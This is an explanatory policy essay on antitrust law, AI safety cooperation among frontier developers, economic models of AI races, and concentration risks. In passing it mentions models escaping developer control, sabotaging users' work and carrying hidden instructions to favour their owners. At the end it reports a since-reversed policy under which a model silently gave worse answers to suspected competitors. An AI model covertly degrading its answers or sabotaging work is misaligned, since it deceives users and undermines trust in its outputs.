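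American law generally protects companies from antitrust suits when they lobby the government together, even for a law that would ruin a competitor. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court denied that protection to companies that manipulate the vote of a private body. An AI company that asks Congress for an unfair licensing rule is therefore usually safe, but one that packs a standards committee with its supporters to get the same rule may not be.

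The Frontier Model Forum is an organisation of leading AI developers that pays for outside safety research and arranges information sharing. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that neither SpaceX's AI division nor any start-up or smaller company belongs to it. The membership list alone doesn't show that the forum has excluded anyone. But if regulators required companies to test models using the forum's methods, those with no vote in the forum would have to follow rules written by their competitors.

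Amodei has also supported an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision. Such a body could update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. Its independence would depend on who voted, who paid the staff and whether the government could overrule it. R Street favours private governance partly because competing standards bodies might be harder to capture than one regulator. That seems doubtful if the same six companies are the main customers of each one.

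Evaluators who work inside a company raise a similar problem. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them. Evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them may also hope for a job at the company they are judging. Public funding and a waiting period before evaluators could join a developer would reduce that temptation, though the wait might discourage good engineers from becoming evaluators.

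### What competition law already allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason," asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) concludes that AI companies could probably legally test each other's models, share accident reports and jointly build test models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models.

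Agreeing to slow down is riskier, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead applies the law to four kinds of pause that Alaga and Schuett had proposed for developers that discover a dangerous ability:

- If each developer decides independently to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, they run a considerable risk of breaking the law.
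- If each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor finds a danger in anyone's model, the risk remains, but the developers have a better argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

The law also gives some protection to companies that want to cooperate. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts and to standards bodies, and companies that notify the government can limit their damages. These protections don't cover agreements to restrict output. Companies can ask the Department of Justice in advance how it would react to a plan, but Just Security warns that an answer often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. In December 2024, the government also withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

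A favourable answer from the Justice Department wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason, where courts weigh effects on competition. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers may bar courts from weighing other benefits against lost competition.

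### The slowdown and the lawsuit

In September 2026 Amodei called for democratic governments and AI companies to manage the pace of AI development together. Economic models of AI races help explain his reasons. He wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

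On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an order for the companies to stop. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case was at the complaint stage when Stan described it on 20 September.

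The plaintiffs rely only on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They will probably struggle to prove an agreement, because companies can praise the same idea, and even slow down at the same time, without having promised each other anything. Weeks of private talks make an agreement more plausible, but the talks could have been about testing or security.

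A slowdown could make the leaders money even if it excluded nobody, since each could sell its current model for longer before paying to train the next one. But it would help followers catch up. Amodei says Anthropic would prefer to slow only the development of the best models and leave companies that are behind unrestricted, which would weaken entrenchment. If the leaders agreed to slow down and then persuaded the government to hold back everyone else, they would keep their lead and save money on training.

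### The proposed antitrust exemption

Senators have tried to give developers clearer permission to cooperate. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. In July, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026).

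The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of control and theft by foreign powers. It would also let them agree to delay or limit AI development or release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing, though they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing these risks was essentially their only purpose.

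People who helped the sponsors with the bill argue for it in Just Security. They point to distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum's director says has helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The director also testified that antitrust worries had kept the forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, and small developers could use the bill as well as large ones.

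Sharing information about an attack seems unlikely to harm competition, but the permission to limit releases is more troubling. The bill expressly rules out boycotts, price-fixing and dividing up markets when companies share information, but not when they agree to delay or limit AI. The companies' notices to the Justice Department would also be secret.

Suppose three leading developers agreed to offer their newest models only to a few dozen trusted partners for six months, to prevent distillation. Start-ups outside that group would have to compete against companies with better tools, and might never learn that an agreement existed. If the developers proved that preventing distillation was their real purpose, the government could stop them only by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if it harmed the start-ups.

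An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), had a stronger safeguard. It would have required the companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission as well as the Justice Department, and let either agency end the exemption if it found that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. Restoring that power would let officials object to a good-faith safety agreement that unnecessarily shut out competitors.

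*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google among the bill's supporters. Google's representative welcomed the chance to work with others on "much-needed standards and benchmarks." This work is useful, but it can also exclude rivals. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred official guidance to an exemption, and one warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

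*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." Hanley and Rao, who write for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, want to set terms for safety talks while they wait for better leadership in Washington. Even without an exemption, the Justice Department could answer companies' urgent questions within days, and the government could publish guidance on which safety conversations it considers lawful.

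A mandate to slow AI development has two advantages over a private agreement between companies. Developers don't need an antitrust exemption to pause when the law requires it, and legislators, not the leading companies, decide in public whether trailing companies must pause too.

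## What economic models say about the number of developers and risk

The argument for making every AI developer slow down together is that a developer that takes more care on its own loses ground to the others. Economists have turned this argument into formal models, most of which contradict the claim that fewer developers would make AI more dangerous. In these models, the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone generally rises with the number of competitors, but competition can make firms more careful to avoid ordinary product failures.

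### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

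Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to its rivals, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, and suppose both choose the same *s*. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/2. Neither team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the cost:

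> s × e/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

If *µ* and *e* are both 1 and there are two teams, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With three teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. The safety level falls to 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

The table uses the paper's formulas with *e* set to 1. Dropping every precaution can make up for any gap in skill when *µ* is 1, but skill matters far more when *µ* is 10.

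| What each team knows | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Risk with two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 10 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 10 | 9.7% | 14.0% | 21.9% |

An extra team usually raises the risk. It lowers the risk only when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Such races are fairly safe to begin with. With *e* at 1, a third team reduces the risk only if *µ* is above about 5, where the risk with two teams is already about 5 percent.

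Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

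In some versions of the model, a cautious public project improves the outcome even though it adds a developer, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to slow down. The model also suggests that a leading company could ask for regulation for a reason other than regulatory capture, since a rule that binds everyone lets the company take more care without falling behind.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

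*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. In the main case, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period," which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

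A lab that delays development knows more about safety by the time it builds its most dangerous models, because safety research keeps adding knowledge that makes every later month safer. But the lab also spends more months running models that are already dangerous. Without progress in safety research, delay would only add risk.

Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month." A lab keeps slowing down as long as that value exceeds what the month costs it. For *N* labs, the cost is

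> under a common rule: r
>
> for a lab in a race: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate on future profits, 0.25 percent. *π* is the commercial prize for leading at the end, as a share of the industry's final value, and Gan sets it at half. *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning that prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

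A catastrophe would destroy all three labs' profits, but each lab counts only its own loss. This hazard externality turns *r* into *Nr*, which raises the hazard reduction a lab requires before accepting a month of delay from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points to that requirement, because a lab that waits loses ground to its rivals. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive at the same time, so none loses ground.

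| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

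The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose *κ* so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model adds the comparison with 69 months. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent.

The 69-month figure is also hard to take literally. The labs would do almost no capability research for nearly six years while their computing power doubled every six months, growing nearly three-thousandfold. Investors would be unlikely to fund that. The version with at most a year's delay is more plausible, and it still cuts the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

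### When another lab makes the others race harder

In Gan's model, labs race harder as their number grows because Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given pace is the same however many labs there are. Each lab is therefore responsible for a smaller share of the hazard when there are more labs. The loss from a month's delay rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

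If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the loss from a month's delay is about 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.25 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. A fourth or fifth lab makes the others hurry slightly less, mainly because each lab's expected share of the prize shrinks. In Gan's calculations for up to five labs, total risk still rises because a catastrophe can start in more places.

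This second assumption seems more realistic for accidents inside a company, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because five companies training dangerous models have more chances to make that mistake than three do. More labs mean more total risk under either assumption, at least with Gan's numbers.

The models make different assumptions about computing power. In Gan's model, each lab has its own, so a new lab adds to the total, while in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, labs divide a fixed total. The second assumption better describes what would happen if a mandate drove out a developer that rents its chips, because the remaining developers could rent those chips. Both models still imply less risk after a developer leaves.

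### Why audits don't slow the race

According to Gan, labs would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once, because they would all work from the same frontier. A lab's research would speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it couldn't get ahead. That research would also change the hazard and the arrival date in the same proportion, so the lab would weigh them as the whole industry would. Both extra terms would then disappear, a lab's loss from a month's delay would fall to *r*, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule.

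Real releases fall well short of this. A company that publishes a model six months after building it has already had a six-month lead, and it may keep its training methods secret. Published findings also help foreign competitors, an effect Gan leaves out. A law that discouraged open-weight releases would remove some of the sharing that slows the race, but today's releases may do little to slow it.

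Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but sets no limit on speed. These audits, whether voluntary or compulsory, don't change the prize or a rival's chance of winning it, so each lab gains as much as before by going faster.

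Audits could still make AI safer. Suppose they led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, about the same improvement as going from three labs to two. If the cost of the audits also drove out a lab, that would also reduce risk in this model.

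The faster race is less believable than the direct benefit. A lab that uses 75 percent of its computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety has none left for customers. In Gan's model, labs accept this because serving customers earns them nothing, but real developers need sales to pay for their chips. They might instead take the computing power for extra safety work from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single regulated lab that does this without slowing its research, which reduces the risk from 75 to 51 percent.

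A lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the rule's pace, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

### How two rivals can hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. Real developers watch each other and react, which can make restraint possible without a law. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or society's preparations, advances at a constant fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while at least one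 firm is above the threshold.

The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing together with the safety threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The "effective hazard" summarises in one number how dangerous racing is. Which behaviour can last, in the sense that neither firm gains by departing from it, depends on two limits:

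> only racing: effective hazard below (1 − g)(α − β)
>
> racing or pacing: effective hazard between the two limits
>
> only pacing: effective hazard above (1 − g)α

Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed. The limits are then 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is 0.9, both firms do better by pacing, but each will still race if it expects the other to. A firm gives up some growth whenever it slows down, but it loses less overall if its rival slows down too, because it then avoids the damage from the rival's growth.

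Faster safety progress lowers both limits and makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the limits would be 0.25 and 0.5, and an effective hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. But if safety starts too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued.

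Hidden capabilities make pacing harder because a firm can cheat before its rival notices. Suppose each firm learns of the other's progress only when the other deploys a model, six months after building it. If keeping pace with safety means moving at half of full speed, a firm that secretly raced for those six months would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Its rival could then start racing too, but that wouldn't erase the lead. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep pacing only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough.

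Transparency rules may therefore have a benefit that Gan's model leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal progress before deployment. If rivals learned of a sprint quickly, starting one would be less attractive, even without a legal speed limit. The accord's audits would do little to discourage sprints, because the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

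Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite: knowing more about capabilities generally increases the danger. In their model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only cut its own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can instead reward a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves. Their model fits frontier developers better, because these companies release several AI systems a year. But learning that a rival is ahead could still do harm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe development and a faster but riskier kind. Falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice.

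Fudenberg and Koh's model always has two firms, so it can be used to study when rivals can cooperate but not what happens when a third enters. Monitoring five rivals may be harder than monitoring one, but the model doesn't include that comparison. The firms in the model hold back without an agreement, which limits their antitrust risk.

### When customers punish failures

Many AI failures are ordinary. For example, a travel agency might lose business because its chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models such failures in a market where one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The supplier and the firms can all pay for extra safety training. If an accident happens, the firms face damaged reputations or fines.

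Competition makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. The labs in Gan's model also try to take business from each other, but by going faster.

Tsoy's formulas imply that when two firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the amount of safety data halves accident costs, each firm aims for about 1.3 times the safety level that would maximise industry profit. With five firms, the ratio is about 1.9. But the safety level each firm aims for is about 20 percent lower with five firms than with two, because each firm sells less and so has less to gain from preventing accidents.

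Adding firms can raise or lower total safety investment, partly because a supplier with more customers has more reason to invest. Tsoy's result therefore doesn't mean that more firms always make products safer. Every firm benefits from safety work on the underlying model, so the supplier can earn more by doing it. It may still invest too little, since it receives only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates.

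The model also has only one AI supplier, so it describes competition among companies that use AI, not among frontier developers. It applies most directly to start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes.

### How a weak rule can backfire

A safety standard can make a product less safe if it lets one company leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI model and specialists that adapt it for uses such as medicine or law. The developer chooses its level of safety first, and each specialist then adds as much more as it wants.

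A simplified example with invented numbers and one specialist shows how this can happen. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $8 million, which the developer and the specialist share equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*² million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds 2 units, for a total of 4, and makes a profit of $12 million.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 3.5 units of safety. The developer adds none itself, because the specialist will still have to reach 3.5. The developer's profit rises to $14 million, while the specialist's falls to $1.75 million. The rule has lowered the product's safety from 4 units to 3.5.

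A stricter rule avoids this. With a minimum of 5 units, the specialist would lose money doing all the work, so the developer has to help, and safety rises to 5. Rules for both companies can work even better. If the developer has to supply 3 units and the finished product must have 6, each company adds 3 and makes $15 million. Both are better off than without regulation, because neither can leave the work to the other.

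Laufer and colleagues prove that a safety requirement can backfire in a broad class of such games, but only when the required level is no higher than the market would have reached anyway. The requirement doesn't backfire when it applies to the developer alone.

Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of a simple cost formula and their omission of competition and detailed bargaining. In Tsoy's model, the supplier negotiates its fee after deciding how much safety work to do. If it does less, its customers have to spend more to meet the standard, so they agree to a lower fee. Backfiring seems more likely with small customers that pay a list price than with large ones that can bargain.

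In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety investment, but a very strict one can make the supplier leave the market or discourage firms from using AI.

### What decides whether competition helps

The table compares the assumptions that matter most for the number of competitors.

| Model | Who bears the harm | Do customers reward safety? | Reward for being first | Effect of more competitors |
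|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team | No | Winner takes all | Usually more risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone | No | Very large | More risk |
| Gan | Every lab | No | Better odds of a prize worth half the industry | More risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | No | Higher profits while ahead | Not studied |
| Tsoy | The firm whose product fails | Yes | None | More safety than the industry would choose, but the level can fall |
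| Laufer and colleagues | Not modelled separately | Yes | None | Not studied |

A winner-take-all prize makes a race more dangerous, but removing it doesn't make competition good for safety. In Gan's main model, even with no reward for arriving early, the loss from a month's delay doubles from 0.5 percent with two labs to 1 percent with four, because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard.

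Who bears the harm matters more than the number of labs. If each of Gan's labs counted all the hazard its own research added, the cost of a month's delay would stay between 2.5 and 2.75 percent with two to five labs. The labs would still race for the prize, but their number would make little difference to how hard they raced.

Competition increases safety only if a safer company also wins business from its rivals. Without this assumption, the result reverses. In Tsoy's model, firms lose sales when their products fail, so they compete partly on safety. In the catastrophe models, a disaster ruins careful and careless developers alike, and customers don't favor careful developers beforehand.

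The same AI model can create both kinds of risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to prevent many kinds of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. But it argues that companies neglect the research needed to understand rare catastrophes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

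Some mandates could make competition better for safety by giving customers more information. If developers had to report incidents, a hospital could compare how often each developer's models gave dangerous advice and choose the safest. Reporting would do much less to reduce harm to outsiders, which customers have little reason to pay to prevent. Making developers liable for that harm would give them a reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount they could pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is worth.

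## Oversight, shared failures and power when few companies build frontier AI

The number of developers matters for reasons besides racing. Having fewer makes supervision easier in some ways, but it also makes customers more dependent on each developer and concentrates power.

### What regulators can see

A regulator with a fixed staff can give each developer more attention when there are fewer developers. Its inspectors have more time to learn how a company trains its models and to notice a test result that looks wrong. Spies also have fewer places from which to steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy.

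If a few companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, officials have to hire from those companies or rely on what those companies tell them. This was a problem in June 2026, when the US government's order on foreign access took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. Officials feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other companies' public models could find the same minor software flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

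Anthropic knew more about its safeguards than anyone else, but it also had the most to lose from the order. Officials could at least check its account against rivals' models, a comparison that a regulator supervising a single developer would not have.

When access returned, Anthropic said it would let the government test future models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how severe such weaknesses are, Bove reports. The scale would help officials compare developers, although the developers would have written it.

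*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models what happens when a supplier controls much of the evidence about its own product. The supplier decides how much inspection to allow and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the product, and the regulator can impose penalties only when it has evidence. A customer that can't easily switch suppliers gains less from discovering a fault, so it monitors less. Fewer faults come to light, and the supplier spends less on preventing them.

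In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the supplier does nothing. With high switching costs it is 37 percent, and with much lower ones 27 percent. By the same formulas, removing switching costs entirely would still leave it at about 21 percent. Adding strong audit rights for an independent body reduces it to zero, however hard it is to switch. The numbers are only illustrative, and the audits are about as effective as certain detection. Still, judging by the model, a regulator short of evidence would gain more from a right to inspect than from an extra supplier.

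### When a customer can't easily switch

A regulator may hesitate to suspend a company whose models run critical services, as governments have hesitated to let large banks fail. The Pentagon found it hard to leave a supplier in 2026, though it was leaving because of a contract dispute, not a safety fault.

Claude was the first AI model on the US military's classified networks. In March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using it within six months. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who delayed the change and others who went back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon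 evict Claude?* reports that installing a different model takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer.

The change went faster than the contractor feared. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

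It is less certain how well the replacements work. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reports that the technology chief of Palantir, whose military software had used Claude, said the switch hadn't hampered operations. But Palantir is a contractor with an interest in defending its product. Later that month, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, but the reports of difficulty they link to are from March, when the switch had barely begun.

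Seven months is tolerable in a contract dispute but would be far too long if a regulator had found that a model was sabotaging its users' work. The Pentagon could leave Anthropic only because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold capable alternatives. Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model," and the military now uses several. If only two developers had existed, dropping Anthropic would have left the Pentagon reliant on one company again.

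The June suspension shows that a government can act quickly against a popular model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling both models. But its other models and every rival's stayed available. The government also restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies before lifting the remaining restrictions, which may mean it considered some users too important to cut off for long.

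Foreign customers had no say in any of this. Gomez (2026) argues in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* that countries should therefore run AI models on systems they control. His company sells such models, so he would benefit financially if countries took this advice. Doing so would protect a hospital in Germany from a decision made in Washington, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to withdraw, as open weights do.

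Regulators can reduce dependence even if the number of developers stays the same. They could require critical services to keep a second supplier ready and to rehearse switching to it. They could also suspend a single faulty model instead of a whole company, as long as the company's older models are good enough to take over.

### When models share the same faults

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each model has a 1 percent chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. On average, faults affect one hospital a year, whether or not the hospitals all use the same model. But if they all use the same one, about once a century every hospital fails at the same time, and none can take another's patients. If they use ten models that fail independently, it is practically impossible for all the hospitals to fail together.

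Relying on one algorithm can also make decisions worse even when the algorithm works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking from a supplier that sells the same one to everybody. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the supplier's ranking, the second firm to choose takes the next name on the same list. With its own ranking, it may find a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked.

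Take three candidates worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to an employer. Suppose a firm's own evaluator puts the best one first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models the paper considers, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. This gives the following expected values for a firm's hire:

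| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | $124,100 | $124,100 |
| Only the first firm buys the algorithm | $127,700 | $122,900 |
| Both buy the algorithm | $123,600 | $123,600 |

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each do better by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had bought it. This can happen at any level of human accuracy, as long as a second independent opinion is worth having and a firm does better when its rival judges less accurately.

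The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and a much better algorithm would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to gravely threaten overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. So for AI safety, the danger of everyone failing at once probably matters more than a small everyday loss of quality.

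Having more developers reduces that danger only if their models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent.

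Buying from different companies gave limited protection against shared errors. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 or 14 points more often than two average models. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or an underlying design mattered more than accuracy. Models from different developers may be growing more alike as they improve, so today's frontier models could be less varied than the number of companies suggests.

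Using a variety of models still helps somewhat. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If all of them used the same model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants still got none, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of that gap is harmless, because accurate models should all reject an applicant who can't do the job.

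Other tests have found that models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it with the same mistake.

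These are errors of knowledge and judgement, which models can share because they learn from much the same text. A fault that one company introduces, such as a hidden instruction to favour its owner, wouldn't automatically appear in a rival's model. Having more developers therefore protects better against deliberate tampering than against common misconceptions. One advantage of concentration is that a company serving most users can repair most of the damage with one update, provided it finds the fault.

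### Who can check the strongest models

Outside researchers can find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not disclose, but they need access to the model. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns of a "permissioned frontier" where a few private companies decide who may study the best systems. He cites an Anthropic policy that let a model silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Under that policy, a scientist studying how models learn from one another might have published wrong results without knowing why. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

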